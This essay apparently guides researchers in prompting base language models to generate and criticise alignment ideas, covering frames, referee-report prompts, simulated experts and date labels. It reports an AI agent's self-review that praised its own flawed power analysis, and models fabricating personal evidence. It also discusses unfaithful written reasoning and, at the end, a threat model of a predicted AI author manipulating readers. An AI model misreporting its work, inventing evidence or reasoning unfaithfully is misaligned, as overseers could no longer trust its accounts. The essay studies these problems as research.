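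Dating a document 2028 doesn't give the model any knowledge from 2028. In the discussion of *training goals for large language models*, the post's author agrees with a commenter that prompting a model trained on human writing probably won't produce a textbook from the future. The commenter points to Minerva, a Google model that did surprisingly well at mathematics after training on a great deal of correct mathematical reasoning. But nobody has billions of tokens of people solving problems closely related to alignment. That is a reason to doubt that a future-dated prompt will produce a finished solution, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will produce a suggestion worth testing.

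**An expert's private notes**

> Tues 9 May
>
> Still don't know if the written reasoning does anything. Planted hints only catch what I plant. Cutting it off halfway tells me nothing on easy questions, it had the answer already.
>
> Walked home wondering how you'd catch a person at this, someone who decides first and writes up the reasons afterwards. Reading the reasons more carefully wouldn't help, they'd be good reasons. You'd have to

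The continuation might run:

You can test whether smooth reasoning is evidence for a model's answer by forcing the wrong answer, having the model write the reasoning for it, and seeing if anyone can tell which argument is which. If the argument for the wrong answer is just as smooth, the smoothness wasn't evidence that the original answer was right.

Notes are good for getting half-formed ideas along with the thinking that led to them. Their order is more useful than the paper's, since the writer works towards a proposal instead of defending one already announced. This proposal is flawed, because a model that can argue convincingly for both answers may still have relied on its reasoning when it chose one. But a reader can see the flaw, and fixing it might lead to a useful idea.

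In a diary, the model makes up private experiences, such as a conversation over lunch or a quick run on forty questions that "mostly worked". These are harder to spot than a fake citation because readers don't expect a diary to have sources. Longer continuations also tend to drift into describing the writer's day, so generating a few sentences at a time is usually enough.

**A list of open projects**

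> **Open projects: does a model's written reasoning determine its answer?**
>
> This list is for the group meeting. The projects are independent, and each should take one person about three months and need no access to weights.
>
> 1. **Planted errors.** Change one number halfway through a model's reasoning and let it continue. Find out when the error reaches the answer and when the model corrects it without saying so.
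> 2. **Sorting questions.** Models may need written reasoning only for questions they can't answer at once. Find a quick way to identify those questions before running any other test.
> 3. **Human readers.** Remove the final answer from the reasoning and ask people to predict it. Study the cases they get wrong.
> 4.

A list yields the most ideas per continuation, all in the same format and short enough to compare quickly, but with little reasoning behind them. The model has no results to report, so it's more likely to invent the conditions for a project, such as a convenient dataset that doesn't exist. It may also present a question as open when somebody answered it years ago.

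One sample project intervenes on a model, one sorts questions and one studies people. They differ to make it harder for the base model to settle into one pattern. Short lists are prone to repetition. An early GPT-3 user who wanted titles for surreal paintings worked around this by starting with a story about a hall of paintings, "each more surreal and mysterious than the last", and switching to a plain list after collecting a few good titles. Even so, the printed list includes *The Great Masturbator*, a real painting by Salvador Dalí, and later *The Great Masturbator, Part II*.

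The same user recommended adding the best new items to the list and running the prompt again. For research projects, this gradually teaches the model what the researcher likes. It also narrows the search, so it's wise to keep the original list and return to it occasionally.

### What the wording gives away

If the heading above said "For first-year students" instead of "For the group meeting", the projects would probably become easier and more conventional. Every choice of words is evidence about who is writing. With $a$ again standing for a kind of author, $x$ for the prompt so far and $c$ for a further detail, the weights change according to

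$$p(a \mid x, c) \propto p(a \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, a).$$

Suppose a prompt fits an expert and a student equally well until the user adds three details that are each twice as common in students' writing, such as a definition that no specialist would need. If the details are independent, the odds that the writer is an expert fall from 1:1 to 1:8, and the probability falls from 50 to about 11 percent. This can happen even if the prompt has an eminent professor's name at the top.

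This is why practitioners advise demonstrating the wanted behaviour, not just describing it. Opening the notes with an unconventional remark that holds up works better than stating that they belong to a brilliant and unconventional scientist. A base model asked to be thorough, explain things simply and point out errors may instead write a comic dialogue in which an exasperated tutor rejects everything the pupil says. A few lines of an ordinary lesson between a teacher and a student would demonstrate the same qualities. Practitioners find dialogue especially reliable for base models, perhaps because it makes clear who speaks next and what kind of reply should follow.

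It's hard to notice what your own prose reveals, and one solution is to have a model write the prompt. The user gives a base model the header and a rough outline, samples several openings, picks the one that reads most like the work of a good researcher, and cuts it just before the first proposal to use as the prompt. In *Cyborgism*, janus gives a similar reason for writing very little by hand, which is that janus often works in styles that are hard to imitate without spoiling them. janus usually adds only half a sentence or even a single word within the model's text. janus has also drafted forum posts from outlines with GPT-3, and keeps old outputs as a library of openings to reuse or alter.

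A tuned model can also draft the opening, and will follow the outline more faithfully. But its prose may be recognisable as a chatbot's, and a base model trained on recent web text could then continue in that style. Whichever model writes the draft, the user needs to check it for invented facts and for ideas the model has included in the background. An interesting proposal is worth keeping even if the user discards the opening that contains it.

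### Which documents tolerate drift

As a continuation gets longer, it moves away from the style and content of the prompt, because the model is increasingly continuing its own text. How much this matters depends on the genre. If a character in a story suddenly mentions a second moon, the model can carry on as though the author intended it. But a technical paper whose definitions change between sections is a bad paper, and worse text tends to follow, for the reason given earlier from *Cyborgism*.

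If each sentence has a one in twenty chance of departing from what came before, the chance that twenty sentences contain no departure is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. Any departure can invalidate a derivation, whereas in fiction most are harmless and a few are improvements. For a derivation, the chance of avoiding errors would be even lower if the model also picked them up from its own text in other ways, such as by misreading a symbol it had defined badly.

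Drift does less harm in some kinds of non-fiction than in others. People who worked with GPT-3's base models in 2023 found moral philosophy promising, because a model that tries out several positions on a vague question can be useful even when the positions don't fit together. They expected even a little drift to be a problem in technical alignment research, though less so in parts of a project such as looking for possible methods. Poetry was less promising than other creative writing, since the models mostly produced unadventurous rhymes.

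These reports are about models much weaker than current ones, and newer base models can presumably stay on course for longer. The difference between genres should remain, because it depends on how many continuations would still make a good document. For a technical problem, that favours a paper frame with short continuations. For a question that is still vague, a dialogue or an essay can run for pages, and the researcher can later put any ideas worth keeping into a paper frame to see whether they make sense there.

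### Pantheon and the problem of one's own notes

A frame can work well until the user adds something to it. The clearest case is in *Pantheon Interface* (2024), which describes an experimental writing program from the cyborgism project. The user types thoughts one at a time, as in a diary, and AI characters called daemons comment or ask questions. The AI is meant to prompt the human, and the designers used the program for things like brainstorming projects and keeping work logs.

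The designers originally meant the daemons to run on a base model. They spent a lot of time writing prompts for characters with interesting personalities, some of which worked fairly well alone. But the user's thoughts looked nothing like the prompts, and the characters would "always collapse into chaotic nonsense" when they encountered them. The designers blame base models' sensitivity to changes in tone and style, or to anything else that the prompt makes unlikely. They also struggled to invent situations in which a character would plausibly be responding to the user's text.

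So the designers used chat models to write the comments, with GPT-4o as the default. Each daemon has a system prompt, which sets its character, and a series of further prompts that the model answers in turn. In the default daemons, the model first lists many possible comments and then narrows them down to one. Switching to chat models had fixed the incoherence but caused mode collapse, in which the model kept giving the same stock responses, so the designers selected for surprising comments. One user complained that the narrowing often lost better questions, and a designer replied that they had noticed this too.

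The designers kept the base model for one task, predicting the user's next thought. Styles didn't clash in this task because the user's text was the whole document and the model only had to continue it. They sometimes found the predictions interesting, but considered this far from the best use of a base model.

Their account has no figures, and it doesn't separate the two explanations. Perhaps the characters failed because of the user's style, or perhaps because the documents gave them no reason to answer. Either problem can occur when a researcher pastes notes into a frame. Take this constructed note, dropped into the introduction of the future paper above:

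> ok so hint tests = only what we plant?? and truncation is useless for easy qs. ask Priya

No workshop paper contains such a line. After it, the likeliest document may be an unfinished draft with comments left in, or a web page that has scraped two texts together. There are a few ways around this:

- Let the notes be the document. Put a date at the top and have the model continue in the same scrappy style, as Pantheon did with its predictions. The simulated author is then somebody who writes and probably thinks much like the user, which limits how far the ideas will stray from the user's own.
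- Rewrite the notes in the voice of the frame. The first half of the example becomes "Hint tests detect only the influences that a tester has planted", and the reminder about Priya goes.
- Give the document a reason to contain somebody else's words. An expert's notebook can quote an email from a colleague and then respond to it, in which case the email may be as scrappy as the original note.

Pantheon's designers proposed automating something like the second and third of these. A language model would write a new prompt each time, working the user's text into the base model's document without interrupting the story. They also suggested using other sampling methods to steer the base model into accepting premises that are hard to establish by prompting. Their last idea, which they had tried only a little, was a hybrid daemon in which a base model and a chat model each write part of the thinking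 behind a comment. The base model would supply unusual material, and the chat model would turn it into a reply that made sense to the user.

A researcher can do the first of these by hand with any chatbot. They give it the frame and the notes and ask it to rewrite the notes in the frame's style without adding claims. They then need to check the result line by line, because the base model will treat any plausible suggestion the chatbot adds as settled background, and every later continuation from that frame will build on it.

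## Writing a document whose continuation is criticism

Criticism is easier to prompt for than a new idea because several common genres nearly always contain it, including referees' reports, letters of reply and the comments under a forum post. The user's draft can also appear in these documents as it is. Pantheon's characters became inconsistent when the user's notes interrupted them, but readers expect a paper and its referee to sound like different people.

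The drawback is that the model will criticize any draft, even a sound one. A report that breaks off after "My main concern is that" has to continue with a concern. So an objection alone is no evidence that the draft is wrong, and the researcher has to judge each objection on its content.

### Where to put the draft

A prompt for a referee's report puts the draft first and the report after it. Reports usually open with a summary of the paper and a compliment, so writing both into the prompt and stopping where the objections begin saves time. The summary also affects what sort of referee the model imitates. A precise restatement of the argument suggests a referee who understood it, while a vague summary suggests someone who skimmed the paper and will ask for more experiments.

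A letter of reply suits a draft with one central claim. Private letters between colleagues can be blunt, and they often discuss a single point at length. A published reply usually defends a rival position, so it can show what the other side would say. Letters also change subject, so the model may move on to the writer's own work or a conference in the spring.

The prompt can also be formatted as a comment thread, with the draft as the post and the model writing the comments. The objections are short and reflect different points of view, and the user can regenerate one comment without changing the others. But real threads are full of praise, jokes and complaints about length, and a model trained on them will produce these too.

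The following template uses the future-paper frame's proposal to compare many runs of the same question. The template and the continuations after it are invented examples of what to aim for. Most continuations from a real base model would be weaker.

> **Manuscript 0417: Detecting Unused Reasoning by Comparing Runs**
>
> *From section 2.* Run a model many times on the same question. If the written reasoning determines the answer, runs that end in different answers should first diverge in the text before the answer. If two runs reason alike to the end and still give different answers, something other than the written reasoning caused the difference.
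>
> **Report of Referee 2**
>
> The authors want to know whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer, and they propose to find out by comparing runs. The method needs no access to weights, which is a real advantage. I have one serious concern. I explain it at some length because I don't think further experiments would remove it.
>
> The argument in section 2 assumes that

A good continuation might be:

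> diverging text is a sign that the reasoning mattered. But two runs on the same question start out identical, and only the random choice of tokens can separate them. Their texts will nearly always diverge before the answer, even if the model ignores everything it has written.

This objection is correct. It also weakens the second half of the test, because two runs with the same reasoning could still give different answers by chance when the answer is sampled.

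The remark about further experiments rules out the most common request in machine-learning reviews, which is to test the method on more models and datasets. Limiting the referee to one concern makes a list of small complaints less likely. The template includes only the part of the paper being criticized, which leaves room in the context window and directs the criticism to that part.

### Asking for one kind of objection

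To get a different kind of objection, change the last sentence of the prompt. For a counterexample, the report could end like this:

> A model could pass this test without using its reasoning at all. Suppose that

And the model might continue:

> it answers yes if the first word it writes is "First" and no otherwise, then writes an argument to match. Runs with different answers diverge at the first word, as predicted, but the argument has no effect on the answer.

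Counterexamples are especially useful because the reader can check them by working through the case, without knowing anything about who proposed them.

Making the referee quote the draft before criticising it helps to find a confused step. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, prompts models for exact excerpts containing the most serious technical flaws, worst first, excluding grammar and formatting. That instruction is for a tuned model, but with a base model the report can end on "The step I can't follow is the one where the authors write" and an opening quotation mark. Searching the draft for the quoted words then shows whether the model is criticising something the author wrote.

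Missing related work is the hardest to get because the natural continuation is a citation, and the model may make one up. It's better to stop at a point where a description has to come next:

> The authors do not mention the closest earlier method, which took a model's finished reasoning and

If the continuation describes cutting the reasoning at each sentence and sampling new endings, the researcher can search for that method, though the continuation doesn't establish that such a paper exists. A tuned system that can search the literature is better suited to finding related work. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes one that draws on outside sources and names relevant papers the authors left out, where a competing system found none. The evidence for this advantage is rather weak because it is a language model's summary of another language model's judgements, but a reader can look up the papers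 named.

### Gwern's virtual comments

In August 2024, Gwern Branwen discussed a more ambitious version of the comment thread with Rafe Kennedy and Oliver Habryka, whose team runs LessWrong. Branwen's write-up, *Virtual Comments*, proposes that the site show authors simulated comments on their drafts before they publish. He thought feedback from tuned models such as Claude and ChatGPT was often flattering or obvious. Simulating invented characters with suggestive names had helped somewhat, and he expected simulating real people to work better, since most language models were trained on a lot of LessWrong.

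The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Fine-tune a model on all of LessWrong's posts and comments, together with details such as karma, the score a comment gets from readers' votes. If that isn't feasible, put the site's text into the model's context window.
2. Add everything the draft's author has previously written on the site, so that the comments can take up earlier discussions. The software would process this long text once and store the result for reuse, which is called prompt caching. Branwen estimated that processing millions of tokens could take a minute and cost a dollar, too much to repeat for every comment.
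3. Add the draft and sample comments by named users. He suggests Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, himself and the draft's own author. The model can also predict who would reply to each comment, and what they would write.
4. Have the model write a karma score after each comment, and discard the comments with low predicted scores before the author sees them.
5. Request different kinds of feedback separately, by starting the comment with a label such as "Typo:". Other labels would cover tone, confusing passages, terminology, related work, criticism and implications.
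6. Attach the remaining comments to the draft, where the author can vote on them and possibly argue with them. They disappear when the author publishes.

Branwen's sample header for the fifth step puts the karma score before the comment, so it would need rearranging to work with the fourth.

The simplest approach would be to write a high score first and let the model produce a comment to match. Branwen doubted that a model could write a good comment to order like this, with no search or filtering. Whether moving the score makes a difference depends on how consistent the model's predictions are. With $x$ for the page so far, $c$ for a comment and $h$ for the event that readers rate it highly, Bayes' rule gives

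$$p(c \mid x, h) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\, p(h \mid x, c)}{p(h \mid x)}.$$

The left side is what the model writes when the high score comes first. The right side describes writing comments freely and keeping each one with the probability that it would be rated highly. A perfectly consistent predictor would produce the same mix of comments either way. Real models aren't perfectly consistent, and scoring afterwards helps if a model is better at recognising a good comment than at writing one on demand, as it may well be.

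### The invented-experience problem

Habryka showed Branwen some outputs from a base model conditioned on two LessWrong ratings, karma and agreement. The outputs contained made-up evidence, which is a serious fault. Highly rated LessWrong comments often include strong evidence, such as a citation or an account of the commenter's own experience, so a model asked for a highly rated comment invents evidence.

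In Branwen's example, a post suggests that some technique might help, and the simulated Gwern replies that he has tried it more than a hundred times and it never worked. If true, this comment would be extremely valuable and readers would vote for it. But the model has no information about what Branwen has tried, and if the technique is new, nobody can have tried it. Branwen compares this fault to a problem with evidential decision theory, a theory of choice that critics say recommends pursuing the signs of a good outcome over the outcome itself.

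Some made-up numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose 5 percent of all comments report a personal trial, and 40 percent of those get high ratings, compared with 5 percent of other comments. Among highly rated comments, the share reporting a trial is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.30.$$

Asking for high ratings has made such reports six times as common. On the real site, most of them would presumably be honest, but the model invents every one it writes. Putting the score after the comment doesn't solve the problem either, because a model predicting how readers would vote gives a high score to a convincing report, whether or not it is true.

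Branwen suggests sampling comments at random score values instead of high ones. He also suggests generating several comments at every combination of karma and agreement, then either showing the author the whole grid or having the model pick the best comments. Sampling at random scores should make invented evidence less common, but it also abandons the attempt to get better comments. A grid with three levels of each score and five comments per cell would have 45 comments, which is a lot to read from a system meant to put quality before quantity. If the model picks from the grid, it may again favour the comments with the most impressive evidence.

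The ideal would be comments that rely only on reasoning, general knowledge or things people have already published. Branwen couldn't see an obvious way to condition for those. One partial remedy is to write the start of the comment so that it disclaims experience:

> I haven't tried this and can't speak to the empirical side. But I don't think the second step follows even on its own terms, because

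This leaves little room for a story about a hundred failed attempts. It could also make the commenter sound like an amateur and lower the standard of the objection. For that reason, it's worth comparing with an opening that goes straight to the second step.

*Virtual Comments* is a proposal, and the only results it offers are Habryka's outputs. It argues for simulating particular people on the grounds that if even a language model can predict what Yudkowsky would object to, a writer may as well address the objection before publishing. The simulation only has to get the obvious objections right to be useful in this way.

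### A reply to Paul Christiano

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)* (2023), by the pseudonymous ukc10014, describes using a base model and tuned models together to write a response to a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the essay, Christiano considers whether an AI that doesn't share human values might still be a good successor to humanity, partly through a thought experiment in which people simulate other civilisations and hand over control to one that turns out to be nice. The response came out of a project on cyborgism led by Nicholas Kees at AI Safety Camp, a research programme.

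The base model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, from the GPT-3 family. ukc10014 ran it in Bonsai, a program for exploring branching continuations, and mostly generated many short branches instead of a few long ones. Long branches tended to drift into ranting and repetition once the original material dropped out of the context window.

In the first frame, the model discussed the essay in Christiano's voice. This "Pseudo-Paul" gave short, clear lines of reasoning, many starting with "I think", but sometimes sounded like a repetitive parody of Christiano. ukc10014 hadn't carefully checked whether Pseudo-Paul's opinions matched Christiano's documented views.

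ukc10014 wrote a second frame to get away from the essay's own terms. In it, a panel of thinkers discusses what it would mean to take the point of view of the universe. The panel included obvious choices, such as the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, and less obvious ones, such as the writers Donna Haraway and Édouard Glissant. The model's output also included more people to consult, such as Christine Korsgaard and Peter Godfrey-Smith. Some of the sources in the output didn't seem to exist, including an author called "Genersurzenko, V.", though ukc10014 found the ideas attributed to them reasonable. An idea with a false citation can still be worth pursuing, but it needs a new source or a separate argument to support it.

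ukc10014 used GPT-4, a tuned model, through ChatGPT for the more orderly work. It summarised books by Parfit passably, as far as ukc10014 could tell without knowing them well. It broke Christiano's essay down into questions and sub-questions, many of them useful, but none especially surprising after what the base model had produced. It was better than expected at clarifying obscure points, and made a decent attempt at explaining where Christiano and a commenter disagreed.

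GPT-4 also drafted the response. ukc10014 then tried to improve the draft by giving GPT-4 summaries of other articles and asking for changes. GPT-4 seldom suggested anything interesting when given the whole draft. It did better when ukc10014 chose one section and asked how a particular article was relevant to it. Even then, ukc10014 had to read pages of suggestions, work out which parts GPT-4 had made up, and check that the revised draft was still coherent.

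ukc10014 reported that the base model was useful for generating ideas and surveying unfamiliar ground. The models helped little with planning the research or developing arguments, and the tuned ones gave supportive answers to leading questions. It was harder to get useful criticism of the human's own approach. ukc10014 couldn't tell whether the models had reduced the work or added confusion. The introduction to the finished reply, *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, states that most of the thinking was human.

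That reply does contain real objections. One is that Christiano's thought experiment depends heavily on the word "nice", although the essay doesn't explain precisely how anyone would determine whether a civilisation is nice. But ukc10014 edited the text extensively and added to it, so the finished reply is poor evidence of what the models could find by themselves. The account is one person's unquantified experience with models from 2023 or earlier. Its most useful lesson for criticism may be that the simulated Christiano stayed too close to Christiano's essay, while the strangers on the panel explored more of the subject.

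### How faithful a simulated expert is

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a paper on language models as substitutes for human participants, separates several levels of fidelity. A model can match a group's average answer, the distribution of the group's answers, or one person's answers across several questions. Only the last would justify concluding that Christiano would raise an objection because Pseudo-Paul did, and the paper argues that giving a model a richer persona doesn't achieve it.

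In the best-known test with a philosopher, described in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, who wrote mainly about the mind. The fine-tuning still trained the model to continue text, so the result was closer to a base model than to a chatbot. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then gave the model each question as part of an interview in which Dennett was the next to speak. They collected four of the model's answers to each question, without picking the best ones, and asked 425 people to identify Dennett's own answer among the five.

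Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work scored 51 percent, while the researchers had predicted 80 percent. Readers of a philosophy blog scored 48 percent, and participants without that background scored close to chance. An expert who recognised Dennett's answer on 39 percent of questions and guessed on the rest would also score 51 percent.

The result is impressive for a model from 2020, but it measures how well the model could pass for Dennett in a short answer. Dennett would not have endorsed some of its answers, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn against relying on such a model for a philosopher's views. They also asked general questions, on which Dennett had published a great deal. A researcher who wants criticism of a new draft needs the model to predict Dennett's reaction to something he never read, which the experiment didn't test.

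Later work gives little reason to expect a model given an expert's persona to answer as that expert would. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared six security experts' survey answers with those of several language models given the same expert personas. The models' answers didn't converge on the experts' answers or on one another's. The experts also disagreed substantially among themselves, so there was no single expert view to match. The paper recommends using such simulations to explore a subject and suggest hypotheses, not to replace an individual's judgement.

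A reviewer can also sound more expert without paying attention to what experts notice. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) studied reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They had Gemma 3, a tuned model with 27 billion parameters, review 600 of the papers twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with a prompt stressing the concerns of expert reviewers, such as whether the evidence supports the claims. They classified what each criticism was about and how fully the reviewer argued for it.

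| | Human reviewers | Gemma, ordinary prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses concerning ideas, significance or limitations | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Depth of argument, from 1 to 5 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Questions pointing to a concrete improvement | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The expert prompt closed less than half the gap between Gemma's reviews and human reviews in what they criticised. It changed the form of the criticism much more. Gemma's criticisms were already more elaborately argued than the human reviewers', and the prompt made them far more so. Its questions became less helpful for revising a paper. Gemma did the classifying as well as the reviewing, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. The classification also doesn't show whether any criticism was correct.

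*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which a model's review of its own work had the right form but missed the fault. An AI agent running on MiniMax-M3 wrote a paper that included a power analysis, a calculation of how likely a study is to detect a real effect. The code counted one factor twice, which raised the calculated probability from between 8 and 14 percent to 23 percent. In its review, the agent praised this analysis as the paper's strongest contribution and chose as the weakest point an interpretation that the paper had already hedged. A person skimming the review would probably have found it suitably self-critical.

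*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether models find the same faults as experts. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers, nearly all from *Nature Communications*. Some criticisms came from the journals' human referees and the rest from three tuned models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could search the web and read the papers' supplementary files and code, and none of them was imitating a particular person.

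A single AI reviewer made 27.1 percent of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as the 25.8 percent made by a second human reviewer. All three models together commented on the same part of the paper for 83.0 percent of the human criticisms but made the same criticism for only 46.3 percent, so they were much better at finding the passage an expert objected to than at identifying the objection.

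The models' criticisms also did well on other measures. The scientists rated 60.0 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. Between 82 and 86 percent of the models' criticisms were correct, compared with 92 percent for that reviewer. About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and most of those were correct. These results are much better than *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) would suggest. That survey describes language-model reviewers as too lenient and too vague about flaws in method, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the models were often too harsh about minor issues. Branwen's complaint that tuned models give bland feedback may therefore be out of date, at least for strong models with access to all of a paper's files.

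Authors have also confirmed some serious errors found by an automated review tool. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) quotes one author whose team had missed a bug for months and had to replace seven or eight pages of technical content after the tool found it, and another who had to fix an invalid proof. The tool also sometimes flagged correct proofs as wrong. Specific objections like these are useful from any source because the author can check them against the proof.

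Base models might still have the advantage of producing more varied criticism. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as two human reviewers did, even though the AI reviewers were models from different companies. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated reviews of 60 papers. The average similarity between AI reviews of the same paper was 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews, and the AI reviewers often used identical phrases about papers with very different content. Neither study included a base model. Base models' greater variety on other tasks suggests that they would repeat one another less, but these studies don't show whether they would also find real faults.

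An expert's name in a frame is useful mainly because it changes the range of objections. A panel of five critics with different interests is worth trying even if none of them resembles the person named, as long as the researcher judges each objection on its merits, whoever's name is attached. The researcher then has little reason to worry about fidelity, since two real referees seldom make the same criticism.

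Fidelity matters more when the aim is to prepare for a conversation with a particular person. *DeepConnect* (2026) describes a system for this, built on the tuned model GPT-5.1. The system puts the abstracts of a researcher's publications into the context and instructs the model to answer only from them and to say when they don't cover a topic. This restriction guards against claims of private experience, such as a made-up experiment, though the model may not always comply. It also rules out most objections to a new idea, because the researcher hasn't published anything about it. Users are meant to rehearse their questions with the simulation and then contact the researcher, who can tell them what the simulation got wrong.

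## How author, date and venue labels act, and where they stop helping

The author's name, the date and the venue at the top of a document all act on a base model in the same way. In the training text, some kinds of writing carry a given label more often than others, so putting the label in the prompt makes those kinds more likely. For a text $y$ and a label $\ell$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid \ell) = \frac{p(\ell \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(\ell)} \propto p(\ell \mid y)\, p(y).$$

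Here $p(\ell \mid y)$ is how often a text like $y$ carries the label $\ell$, and $p(y)$ is how common such a text is overall.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 documents on some topic are strong. The label "widely cited" appears on 10 of the strong ones (half) and on 49 of the other 980 (5 percent). So 10 of the 59 labelled documents are strong, and adding the label to a prompt raises the chance of a strong continuation from 2 percent to about 17 percent.

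The rest of the prompt is also evidence of the document's quality. Suppose the opening paragraph is clumsy in a way that is five times as likely from a weak author as from a strong one. The odds of a strong document fall from 10:49 to 2:49, or about 4 percent. This cancels most of the label's effect, so rewriting the paragraph would help more than adding more praise to the header.

These numbers are for a model that has learned the true frequencies exactly. A real model learns them only roughly, though presumably better for labels it has seen often. A much-published researcher's name gives the model information about subject, vocabulary and opinions, but the made-up names in the future-paper frame indicate little except that the text is academic.

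### What a quality label can't do

A label only reweights texts that the model could already have produced. Since $p(\ell \mid y)$ can't be greater than 1,

$$p(y \mid \ell) \le \frac{p(y)}{p(\ell)}.$$

In the example, 59 documents in 1,000 carry the label, so it can't make any text more than about 17 times as likely. An idea that the model wrote once in a million attempts without the label would appear at most about 17 times in a million with it. Strong documents as a group became about 8.5 times as likely. A user could get the same number of them by leaving the label out and drawing 8.5 times as many continuations, so the label saves a lot of reading but doesn't add any ideas. A rarer label can raise the likelihood further, but the model has seen fewer examples of what follows it.

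Documents also earn labels for reasons other than quality. Suppose a tenth of the weak documents in the example make a dramatic claim they can't support, and 23 percent of those become widely cited, against 3 percent of the other weak ones. Overall, 5 percent of weak documents still carry the label. But the 59 labelled documents now consist of 10 strong ones, about 23 with an unsupported dramatic claim, and 26 other weak ones. Prompting with "widely cited" therefore yields more than two documents with unsupported dramatic claims for every strong one. Gwern Branwen's correspondents got invented trials for the same reason when they asked for highly rated comments.

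A venue label can change what a document claims. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of how to use language models safely as predictors, describes an informal trial with text-davinci-003, a tuned model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution. With "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research group), it wrote an introduction announcing that the report presents a full solution.

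The passage that Hubinger and colleagues print promises principles and strategies to come but contains no solution. They note that the prompt produced an article that claims to solve alignment, and that nobody can tell from the article whether it is the model's best attempt. They took one sample per prompt. They also tried some of these prompts on the base model davinci, but at a temperature of zero it mostly repeated itself or recited memorised text.

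They call a prompt of this kind an observation conditional. The user can require that a page with ARC's name on it exists, but not that ARC wrote it or that its contents are true. Their example of an ambiguous title is "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which would suit a serious book and an April Fools' post equally well. They suggest adding observations that a joke wouldn't satisfy, such as the page staying up for several days other than April 1, and detailed technical discussion of it elsewhere. The technical discussion is probably the most useful of these in an ordinary frame, because jokes and press releases seldom attract any.

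The header also stays the same length while the text under it grows. If every generated sentence is 1.2 times as likely to come from a weak author as from a strong one, thirteen sentences are enough to cancel a label that favors a strong author by a factor of ten. With a perfectly accurate predictor, the probability of a strong author wouldn't fall on average. About one run in six would settle on a strong author and the rest on a weak one. But real models make mistakes that no strong author would make, and these lower the probability of a strong author in every run. It's therefore better to cut a continuation at its first bad sentence and sample again from there than to let it run on and rely on the header to improve it.

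### Dates that haven't happened yet

A future date in the prompt gives the model no knowledge from that year. It may also suggest that the text is fiction, since any training documents dated 2050, for example, were fiction, forecasts or misdated.

Hubinger and colleagues say that a model given a future date might predict what people will be writing by then, or it might produce what somebody today would write under that date. Their best guess was that the models of the time did the second, which they call predicting a counterfactual present. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when they told it to write from a later date.

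They also asked text-davinci-002 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing in the text indicated the year. The model seems to have learned to treat text from the future as fake, but it did so inconsistently, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting a report on midterm elections in years that had none and one about snow in New York in July.

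Both of these models were tuned, and the tests were informal. Still, an earlier draft of the paper had used a future date as its example of a label that improved the output, and the researchers removed it after these tests because they no longer thought the effect was clearly real. This result is discouraging, and there is little other direct evidence about future-dated frames.

Developers could make date labels more effective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text later than anything it has seen. They also relay a suggestion from McDonell and Reynolds to label documents consistently by inserting tags with each document's true date and web address at random points in the training text. A future date in such a tag would be stronger evidence of when the document was written than a date in a heading, because a novelist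 can make up a heading but can't add the tag. If some tags in the training data are wrong, though, the model can still treat a future date as a labelling error.

### Predicting a researcher and simulating one

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* examines a more ambitious plan from janus, which is to have a very capable generative model simulate a superhuman alignment researcher and then read what the researcher writes. Part of the appeal is that such a model favours likely outcomes over extreme ones. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example that if you ask for a lot of paperclips, you get a person buying them from a shop, not a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

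Because the model favors likely outcomes, it is also hard to get it to write as a superior author. Most texts credited to "the greatest alignment researcher alive" were probably written by ordinary people who overrate themselves, or by novelists. One remedy is to show the author solving hard problems in the document, then have the model write one of the solutions and check it. This catches some cases where the model is imitating a weaker author, though a good proof is weak evidence of good judgment about alignment.

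The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, argues that people confuse two different things when they talk about simulating researchers. One is to run the researchers themselves, ideally as uploaded minds, for a long time in a stable environment where they can work. The other is to prompt a model like GPT for a johnswentworth post from the year 2050, which only predicts a piece of text. His argument that the second is no substitute for the first goes roughly like this:

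1. The post is worth having only if it contains something nobody has worked out yet. To write it, the model has to generalise a long way beyond any text it has seen.
2. If the model generalises too well, and AI is in fact going to take over before 2050, it will predict that. The most likely "johnswentworth post" is then the work of an AI pretending to be him, written to influence the reader.
3. So the model has to generalise enough but not too much, and nobody knows how wide that window is or whether it exists.
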